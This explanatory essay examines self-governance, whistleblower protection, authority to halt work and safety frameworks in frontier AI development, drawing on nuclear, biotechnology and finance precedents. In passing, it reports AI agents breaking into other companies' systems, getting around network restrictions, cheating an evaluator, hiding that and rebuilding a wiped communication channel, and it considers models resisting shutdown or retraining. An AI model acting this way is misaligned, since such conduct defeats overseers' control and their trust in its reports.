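Early in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that uranium might sustain a chain reaction and make a bomb possible. He asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to withhold their results so that Germany couldn't use them. The field was small enough for him to approach many of its leaders personally, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused. It published a crucial measurement that April, and the effort collapsed.

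The effort to keep research secret revived in 1940, when the war had made the danger more vivid. Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement of how carbon absorbs neutrons, and the National Academy of Sciences arranged with journals to filter out sensitive papers. German physicists, working from a mistaken measurement of their own, chose scarce heavy water over graphite for their reactor. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy contributed to that choice. The secrecy lasted until the American government took it over.

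Szilard and Fermi's agreement to keep information from an enemy succeeded in limiting publication, but it did not restrain research. They were building a reactor at the time and had it running in December 1942. Agreeing to withhold information from an enemy is much easier than agreeing to give up the work.

Influenza researchers did pause some experiments temporarily. In 2011, groups in Rotterdam and Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 researchers announced a 60-day pause on such experiments. They kept to it, extended it to a year, and then resumed work in countries that had settled their safety rules. The modified viruses already existed when the pause began, and both groups published their results during it. In 2014 the American government imposed a pause on funding for such experiments, which lasted three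 years.

Scientific norms failed to prevent gene-edited babies because a single researcher could ignore them. In 2015 Berg helped to organise a meeting on editing human embryos, modelled on Asilomar, and its participants strongly discouraged any clinical use for the time being. In November 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally, since he was not a doctor. Licensing law could punish him only after he had acted.

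Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, give a small mathematical model of why restraint unravels among rivals. They wrote about military uses of AI, but the model applies to any competition. Each actor chooses a level of restraint *r* between 0 and 1, while its competitors' average is *r̄*. Its payoff is

U = β(1 − r)r̄ + γr − κr²

where β is the advantage of carrying on while others hold back, γ the benefit to its reputation from restraint, and κ the cost of restraint. Setting the derivative with respect to *r* to zero gives the best choice:

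r = (γ − βr̄) / 2κ

The more competitors hold back, the less there is to gain from joining them. If everyone ends up choosing the same level of restraint, that level is γ / (2κ + β), or 0.15 with the paper's values of β = 0.8, γ = 0.3 and κ = 0.6.

Those values are invented, so 0.15 isn't a real estimate, but the formula is still useful for comparing cases. At Asilomar, a laboratory that carried on alone might have gained a few months' lead on a paper and been disgraced among its peers. For a frontier developer, β could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No leading developer announced one. Elon Musk signed the letter and unveiled a new AI company, xAI, that July.

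### When scientists govern themselves

In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke looked for precedents that resemble AI development and found only six. Szilard's campaign and Asilomar were the most successful. The others were biology journals' attempts to restrict dangerous publications, an effort in synthetic biology, customer screening by companies that make DNA to order, and an initiative by nanotechnology companies. Loke identified five conditions that seemed to favour self-governance.

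| Condition | Example from Loke's cases | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is salient | War made the German threat real in 1940; nanotechnology had no comparable scare | Present since agents broke into other companies' systems |
| Government may step in | Asilomar's organisers wanted to avoid regulation by outsiders | Partly present; three states have laws but there is no general federal statute |
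| The field is small | Four companies had 80% of the market for synthetic DNA | Few companies, but thousands of employees |
| Gatekeepers help | Journals withheld papers; large drug companies pressed DNA suppliers to screen orders | Weak; a developer can release a model without a journal's approval |
| Eminent scientists support it | Fermi in 1940, Berg in 1975 | Present, though many of them work for the developers |

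Three of the five conditions are at least partly present, which makes some collective effort likely. Loke's conditions explain why such efforts begin better than they explain whether those efforts succeed. The study also selected fields where people had tried to govern themselves, so it can't show how often the same conditions existed and nobody tried. Loke acknowledges this uncertainty and the small number of cases, most of them from biotechnology.

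Collective restraint does not seem to require unanimity. The famous biologists James Watson, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer criticised the Asilomar process and voted against its recommendations, which still prevailed. Loke also observes that governments usually take over from researchers. Congress wrote nuclear secrecy into law in 1946, and the NIH made Asilomar's recommendations binding on the researchers it funded. The NIH had enough influence as a funder to enforce the rules without a licensing system. Frontier developers pay for their own research, so governments have no equivalent grant to withdraw.

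### Whom the scientists left out

Blue and Hogan dispute that Asilomar was a model of good governance. The participants confined the discussion to laboratory safety, which they were qualified to judge. They left aside whether people wanted genetic engineering at all and who should profit from it. In the critics' view, this gave the public the role of learning from the experts and then deferring to them. It also suited the experts, who avoided strict regulation.

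Berg thought the narrow agenda made the Asilomar meeting succeed, and he was probably right that a broader debate would not have produced safety rules in four days. But the critics are right that a group with a stake in continuing its research is badly placed to decide whether to continue. When scientists, lawyers and philosophers reviewed Asilomar's legacy 25 years later, they concluded that the original approach no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests, which have been present in frontier AI from the start, had compromised scientists' claim to govern themselves.

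Cambridge, Massachusetts, showed that people outside the field could assess genetic research. In 1976, the city halted some of the work planned at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents to study it. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work proceed with a few precautions beyond the NIH's. The residents, who did not depend on the research for a living, took longer than the experts at Asilomar but reached much the same view.

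### Publication norms in AI

AI researchers have experimented with publication norms of their own. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, began requiring authors to describe the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. The organisers sent some papers for ethical review and rejected only a handful on those grounds. A year later they replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. The statements may have made authors think about consequences, but authors wrote them after finishing the research, when they could withhold only the paper.

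In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce disinformation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and watched for misuse. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published a replica of the full model, and OpenAI released its own in November, saying that it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay gave researchers some time to study the risks, but one company can impose only a short delay when others know how to repeat its work.

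Frontier developers now keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so they would give up little by agreeing to publish less. Such an agreement would also do little to restrain them, because a model can do harm while its developer is still using it internally.

### Jacob Coxon leaves and Evan Hubinger stays

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing to build self-improving AI first because they trusted nobody else to do it safely.

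Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of misconduct. He told Axios that he had not seen it compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Coxon thought the safety work was genuine but inadequate, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

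Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. Hubinger kept his job. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, speaking in a personal capacity, agreed with much of this. He wrote that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

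A researcher who believes all this has good reasons to leave. Pretraining research makes models more capable, so staying means contributing directly to the danger. A costly departure also makes a warning more credible. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still held shares in OpenAI. Someone who has left can also criticise the company without worrying about a manager's reaction.

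The case for staying depends on who would replace a researcher who resigns. If the replacement is equally skilled but less worried about the risks, the resignation makes the company slightly more reckless without slowing it down. Safety researchers also need access to the most advanced models, which few places outside the developers can offer. Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic despite serious concern about the risks, similarly cites the chance to help design the character of the company's Claude models in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*.

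This reasoning is convenient for people the company pays very well. Carlsmith acknowledges that shares in Anthropic might distort his judgement and says he will try to stay financially comfortable with losing them. A reader asked why he would take the shares at all, since his own findings might one day be a reason not to release a model. It is fair to ask this of anyone whose job is to judge the product.

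Coxon may have been right to leave and Hubinger to stay, because they did different jobs. A capabilities researcher who leaves reduces the work he thinks is dangerous, but an alignment researcher's departure takes away some of the effort to make that work safer. Safety research also helps a company sell its models and reassure its staff, which complicates the case for staying. If Anthropic would build the same systems with or without a plan for controlling them, staying makes a safe outcome more likely but doesn't restrain the company.

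### What the resignation changed

Public attention changed most. The post had more than 115 million views within a day or so, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of interest in AI risk, which grew when the heads of several developers called for a slower pace. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, was gathering senators for a briefing. The day after the resignation, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who shares many of Coxon's fears, joined the company's board and safety committee, though nothing suggests that the resignation caused his appointment.

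The development of new models is a better test, and the effect is hard to find there. OpenAI had told reporters that on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than the best it had released. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports that Coxon, two months after resigning, told a Stanford audience he still felt he was "shouting into the wind". He now thinks coordination between states matters more than protest aimed at companies, and wants an international body to limit training to 5% of AI computation.

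Collective pressure may have achieved more than one person's departure did. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their agents' break-ins, partly in response to the growing concern. The break-ins might have led to the pauses even without the letter, so its effect is uncertain. By signing, employees also made a request of governments and employers but did not agree to stop work themselves.

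Coxon claims that the companies talk about slowing down only to prevent a mass exodus of staff. If he is right, employees have enough power to change what the companies say in public, and a credible threat to leave together might also change what the companies do. A single resignation poses no such threat. Employees organising a mass departure would need to know that enough colleagues would join them, and those who spoke up first would need some legal protection.

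### When agents can do the work

Even a well-organised walkout would stop the work only if the company needed the people who left. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that developers increasingly use AI to build AI. Agents could therefore take over some of the work those people did.

To see how this affects refusal, suppose 100 researchers complete 100 units of work a week. If agents take over half of the work and need no supervision, people do only the other half, so the same staff can complete 100 / 0.5 = 200 units. If 50 researchers then resign, the remaining 50 can complete 50 / 0.5 = 100 units, as much as the full staff did without agents. If agents could do only a quarter of the work, the company could lose just 25 people before falling below its old pace.

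These shares are hypothetical, and the example overstates the agents' contribution because someone has to check their results. But Axios reports that AI's ability to speed up AI research grew enormously within a year, and a company keeps its chips and model weights when its staff walk out.

Refusal still gives researchers leverage, because losing 50 people cuts the company's output from 200 units to 100 while its rivals keep their full staff, a serious threat to a developer that fears falling behind. Automation may also increase the power of the few people who choose the research directions and judge the results, since agents do this less well. Marks says that more senior employees are more worried. But they also tend to own the most shares, and a company that expects trouble from them has a strong reason to automate their work too. Coxon told students at Stanford that technically minded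 people had about a year left to contribute at a frontier developer.

The fourth premise was doubtful even when people did all the work, as Rotblat's departure shows. It now fails when researchers refuse individually, and it becomes weaker for collective refusals each time AI agents improve. Researchers who want to use their bargaining power therefore have a reason to use it soon.

### Rules of conduct for models

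If agents take over the work, developers could perhaps give them the scruples human researchers would have brought to it. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models on 14 September 2026 and invited comments for six weeks. As Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise the draft, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, expand its scope without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave it, or hide its reasoning from human auditors.

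These are sensible rules against a model that acts on its own. OpenAI's agents did some of what the draft forbids when they got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. OpenAI wiped the message board that the agents had been using to communicate, but the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting. The episode is also a reason for caution about written rules, since publishing a rule for models doesn't ensure that training will make them follow it.

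Even a perfectly obedient model would not replace human refusal, because the draft's four rules address a different danger. An engineer who refuses to continue a training run is resisting an instruction from the company. A model that accepts every correction is as useful to reckless managers as to responsible ones. If the company's leaders want to proceed, such a model means they no longer need to find enough people willing to help. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the shutdown rule right for the machine, but point out that it doesn't settle who controls the switch or who is accountable for not using it.

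A developer could write a right of refusal into the rules, as Anthropic did to some extent in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. The reasoning is that large abuses have historically needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check unless models can refuse too.

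However, Anthropic trains Claude, and its rules also forbid Claude to resist being shut down. If Claude declined to help with a project, Anthropic could retrain it, use an earlier version or give the task to a different model. Letting models resist retraining would address this weakness, but it would create the uncontrollable system that the rules are supposed to prevent. A model's refusal can therefore restrain customers and perhaps a rogue employee, but not a determined developer. A company can also replace a human researcher who refuses, but it cannot retrain her, and she can tell other people what it asked her to do.

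## Whistleblowing and the authority to stop work

An employee who sees a danger and does not want to resign may have the power to object inside the company, tell an outsider such as a regulator, or halt the work.

An engineer at a large frontier developer might find that the risk assessment for a model due out on Friday omits a test result in which the model guided testers past a difficult step in making a nerve agent. If she objects, her manager decides whether to restore the result, explain that the test was faulty or tell her to drop it. If she writes to California's Attorney General, someone outside the company learns of the result and may eventually seek a fine, but probably not before Friday. If she can halt the release, the model stays inside the company until someone has dealt with the missing result. If the test turns out to be faulty, the halt will have delayed the release by a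 few days.

### The exit agreements of 2024

William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, later told a Senate hearing that departing employees lost all their equity unless they agreed not to criticise the company or reveal the agreement, the San Francisco Public Press reports. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million of vested shares at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). After the news site Vox revealed the terms that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity. It also released former employees from their promise of silence, unless it had made the same promise to them.

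In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked developers to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate open criticism. They also wanted protection for staff who go public after other routes have failed. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

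Some of this has changed. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon was able to denounce both of his former employers while still holding OpenAI shares, and California now requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But California's frontier AI statute does not explicitly protect an employee who goes public, even when the danger is imminent.

### What California protects

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) gives the fullest protection to "covered employees", defined as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the statute, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they are protected even if they turn out to be wrong or nobody has been hurt. They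 may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. Other employees can report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but they lack equivalent protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule matters because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee,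 which she denies. An outsider can't tell who is right, so the burden of proof may decide such a case.

A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and it must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from speaking up. The official penalty is much weaker, at up to $10,000 per violation according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that amount about every 11 minutes.

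The company must give anyone who reports through the anonymous channel a monthly update. Every quarter, it must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any whom the report accuses. Luskin criticises the law's protections in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), but credits the law with recognising the need for secure channels and for telling employees their rights. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a company can often work out who filed an anonymous report, especially if only a few people are allowed to use the channel.

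Unlike most of SB 53, the whistleblower provisions apply to foundation models of any size. A covered employee at a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic danger from a model below the compute threshold, including some Claude models.

The engineer with the missing result is almost certainly covered if she works on safety tests. If the model is above the threshold, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, so leaving one out may break the law, and a colleague from any department could report it. Below the threshold, the company has no such duty. The engineer would then need reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a catastrophic danger, and a colleague in sales who noticed the same omission would probably have no protection.

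### The late amendments

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, officer or board member. The San Francisco Public Press traced the narrower wording to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill in several ways to address opponents' concerns, for example by dropping independent audits.

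Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told the newspaper that he couldn't recall the details of the late changes. He defended the result as the first law he knew of to protect workers who report an unsafe practice that may not be illegal. The newspaper replied that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways already did so. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a group that co-sponsored the bill, also defended the result. He argued that if too many people qualify for the protections, more of them will use them unfairly, and that developers have a legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets.

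The trade-secret argument for excluding contractors is weak, because the statute protects only disclosures made to officials or within the company. It also exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. Administrative burden is a better reason. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that covering contractors might require extra reporting channels and legal arrangements. Even so, developers often hire contractors for red teaming and safety evaluations, so the exclusion leaves some of the people most likely to find a dangerous result without the statute's protection.

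The statute covers foreseeable risks, so the newspaper goes too far in suggesting that employees are protected mostly after harm has occurred. But the threshold is high. The risk must be of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. As the Institute for Law & AI observes, a danger expected to kill 49 people would not qualify. A cyberattack of any size would not qualify either if a person directed the model. An engineer who has found a worrying result usually can't estimate how many deaths it could lead to, and if she needs a lawyer to find out whether she is allowed to speak, she may keep quiet.

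### Europe and the federal bill

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers more people, and the AI Act applies it to infringements of the Act. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with support from both parties.

| | California SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | Federal bill (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees with responsibility for serious safety risks; others for violations only | Workers, contractors, shareholders, board members and job applicants, plus relatives at risk of retaliation | Current and former employees and contractors |
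| What they may report | Violations, or a danger from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Violations of federal law, security flaws that could allow theft of advanced AI, or failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" |
| To whom | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | The employer or the authorities; the public in some cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
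| Remedy | Lawsuit, court orders, legal fees | Set by national law; the employer must justify its action | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

Europe gives the most protection to people who go public. The directive protects someone who does so after the authorities fail to act in time, or who reasonably believes that the public faces imminent danger. But it covers only reports about breaches of the law, including acts that defeat a law's purpose. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice partly fills this gap for its signatories by listing, as one sign of a healthy risk culture, not retaliating against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks.

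The federal bill does not require a danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths, and employers could not use contracts or compulsory arbitration to make workers give up its protection. But it would protect reports of a *failure to respond* to a danger, so it might not cover a warning given before the company has had time to respond.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* announced that 22 groups had backed the bill, but the committee responsible for it had taken no action by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass.

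### What finance has learned

The best evidence that whistleblowing can work comes from financial fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Most of the employees whose names became known said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed.

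Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to report fraud. People who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, and such claims are common in health care. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in that industry, against 14% in others. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the difference. The study could count only frauds that were eventually discovered, so its figures do not show what share of all fraud employees would report.

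Since 2011 the SEC has run its own reward programme, which pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties collected when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. By September 2024 it had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. It received almost 25,000 tips in the preceding year, more than half of them from two people, which suggests that an AI whistleblower office might have a lot of sorting to do.

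*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. It recommends rewards, protection, anonymous reporting, adequate staff and funding, and advice for people still deciding whether to report. The cases describe people who spoke up, so they are weaker evidence about what would persuade those who stay silent.

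A reward tied to fines would do little in California. Even 30% of the maximum fine for one violation is $300,000, a small fraction of the equity Kokotajlo risked. If the company had broken no law, there would be no fine to share.

Unlike fraud, training a model without knowing how to control it, or testing an agent carelessly, is not obviously illegal. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model under evaluation might escape and reach Hugging Face's systems, and who warned a government body. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that person. Under SB 53, a covered employee would have needed reason to expect a catastrophe, and a break-in at one start-up would probably not have counted as one.

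A broader definition of danger would protect more whistleblowers but wouldn't ensure that anyone acted on their reports. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. The engineer could therefore keep her job and convince an official that she was right, and the company could still release the model.

### Who can say no

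*Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026 by Rosenbacke and colleagues, defines control as requiring identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and interrupt the work in time to change the outcome. These people must also answer for failing to act. A whistleblower meets only part of this definition, because she can detect a problem and challenge a decision but has to persuade someone else to interrupt the work.

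The paper asks every developer three questions. Who inside the company can block a decision, and who is accountable for approving it? Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a procedure for stopping work that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has neither used nor tested such a procedure should say so.

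Every consequential decision would have a named owner and a written record made before anyone acts on it. For the nerve-agent result, the record would include who supplied the evidence, what the engineer objected to and why the owner overruled her, but her name would not be made public. If the model later caused harm, reviewers would check whether the owner had answered her warning in writing. This would make it harder for a manager to ignore her quietly, though he could still write a poor reason and proceed.

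Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose a supervisor inside each developer, paid from a pooled fund and not answerable to the chief executive. The supervisor could block a short list of actions: starting a very large training run, releasing a highly capable model or letting agents operate outside a sealed test environment. A contract could create this power without a new law. The researchers concede that an unwilling developer could withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere, and that lasting oversight would need legislation. Three of them disclose an interest, as they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

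One model for protecting the person who objects is the andon cord in Toyota's factories. Any worker who sees a fault can pull it to stop the line, and nobody may punish her for doing so. A pull first summons a team leader, and the line stops only if they can't fix the fault before the car reaches the end of that workstation. The cord works partly because most pulls cause little disruption, so workers can pull it over small doubts.

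Stopping a frontier training run costs far more. Idling the chips for a 100-day, $120 million run costs $1.2 million a day, not counting any ground lost to rivals. A halt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing $10 billion of damage would still be worth about $10 million, but the company would pay the whole cost while much of the benefit went to the public. Managers therefore have a reason to discourage halts that would benefit society overall. A release is easier to delay because the chips can do other work in the meantime. A developer could copy Toyota's two steps by letting any safety engineer hold a release for 48 hours, during which the decision owner must either fix the problem or overrule the engineer in writing.

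### A stop that nobody has used

A sceptic can object that a power to stop work is unproven until someone uses it. Switzerland's financial regulator used many of its broad powers over Credit Suisse, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept the objection and call an untested stop "a claim, not a fact".

A power to stop work may still be useful even if it is never used. If staff know that a supervisor can block a release, they may fix the problem before a stop is needed, and a well-run company might go years without one. A high count of stops is just as ambiguous, since it could reflect vigilance or careless work earlier on. The paper's preferred measure is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. This is better, but a company can inflate it with trivial objections, so an outsider would need to read some of the records.

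Drills can partly test whether a developer would obey an order to stop work. The developer could have an observer order a halt without warning and measure how long the agents or the training run took to stop. This would show whether the switch works and whether the right person answers the phone. It wouldn't show whether executives would respect a halt that made them miss a product launch. Only a real halt with serious commercial consequences can provide evidence of that.

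Few developers have published anything close to such an authority. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Microsoft 75% for its speak-up culture, quoting a promise that employees can raise concerns anonymously and without retaliation, but this is only a right to object. OpenAI went further in September 2024, when it said that its board's safety committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a Responsible Scaling Officer to approve certain training and deployment decisions. Both powers belong to senior people inside the company, and neither lets an engineer stop work herself.

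Outsiders have less authority to stop work. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September 2026 to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, but Rosenbacke and colleagues found no developer that had said who outside the company can stop work. Insiders' authority to do so comes from the developers' own policies, which the developers can rewrite.

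## Company commitments and safety frameworks

A developer that gives an officer the power to stop a release can also take that power away. Like any other rule, a company's safety policy restrains it only as far as the policy is specific, outsiders can check compliance, and breaking it would hurt the company. The policy also has to be public, because outsiders can't hold a company to a promise they have never read.

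The promise "We develop AI responsibly" is public, but it is not specific, checkable or costly to break. If a company publicly promises not to release a model until a named laboratory has confirmed that the model fails 50 listed tasks, that promise is also specific and checkable. American law makes some broken promises costly, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. But these rules punish deception, and a company that openly announces it is abandoning a promise has usually not deceived anyone.

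### From threshold to decision

A safety framework is a set of if-then promises. The developer picks a few severe risks, typically biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and defines a dangerous level of capability for each. It tests its models at set points. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before it continues work or sells the model, and a named officer or committee decides whether they are good enough. Ziosi and colleagues recommend settling the possible decisions in advance, such as proceeding, strengthening the safeguards, withholding the release or stopping development.

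OpenAI's framework of April 2025 had two thresholds. A model reached "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. The framework required adequate safeguards before deployment for models at either threshold, and also during development for Critical models.

Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help someone with a basic scientific education to make a biological or chemical weapon. It therefore released the model with Level 3 safeguards, including filters for weapons-related requests and tighter controls on copying the weights. The framework worked as intended in this case, but eight days before the release Anthropic had narrowed the Level 3 security standard so that it no longer required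 protection against sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0 of the same document, gives more space to planning and disclosure. Its main parts include a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and "Risk Reports", with rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. It took effect on 24 February, and by 26 May Anthropic had revised it three times.

### How well companies kept earlier pledges

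In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, including to test models before release and to protect unreleased weights from theft. Nine more joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against a rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On weight security, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

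The study shows that outsiders could not check whether 11 companies were keeping this commitment. Those companies may still have protected their weights, since a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would also have scored zero.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below the limits they had set. Four more companies signed later, and 12 of the 20 had published a framework by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded these 12 documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best practice from every framework would have scored only 52%.

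The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 assessed companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its expert panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and five other companies a D or D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people.

Ratings like these show little about what happens inside a company when a promise becomes hard to keep. One possibility is what *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) calls "ethics suppression", in which ethical oversight exists formally but has little effect on decisions because authority, timing or priorities have shifted against it. This differs from "ethics washing", in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for show. In a case of ethics suppression, managers might set up a review board in good faith and then shorten the schedule until the board has time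 only to check paperwork.

Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using governance documents, public statements and reports of controversies, and found that reviewers had lost authority, struggled to escalate concerns and faced pressure to deploy quickly. The concept is useful, but the evidence that competition causes the problem is weak. All four companies compete intensely, so the study cannot compare them with a company under less competitive pressure, and public documents rarely record objections that managers quietly ignored.

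### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original September 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy removed this commitment.

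Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

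The image is from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his sailors tie him up because he knows he will want to get free once he hears the Sirens. Anthropic, by contrast, had kept the power to release itself from its pledge, and it did so when keeping the pledge began to look too burdensome. It already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by developers worthless. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* magazine that without a fixed trigger, danger might build up gradually and never set off an alarm.

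Anthropic's risk reports and outside reviews make its new policy easier to check than the old one. *Time* also reported that the company would still delay development if it believed that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. But Anthropic judges whether both conditions hold, so the new policy obliges it to do less than the old one did.

### A game between two companies

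Anthropic argues that one company's restraint achieves nothing if its rivals keep racing. A simple game shows when this is right. Two developers each choose whether to slow down or race, and their payoffs combine profit with the benefit of avoiding a disaster.

| A company's payoff | If the other slows | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If a company gets 4 by racing alone, 3 when both companies slow down, 1 when both race, and 0 by slowing down alone, it does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer 3. A pledge can't solve this problem, because a company that completely believes its rival's promise to slow down still gets more by racing.

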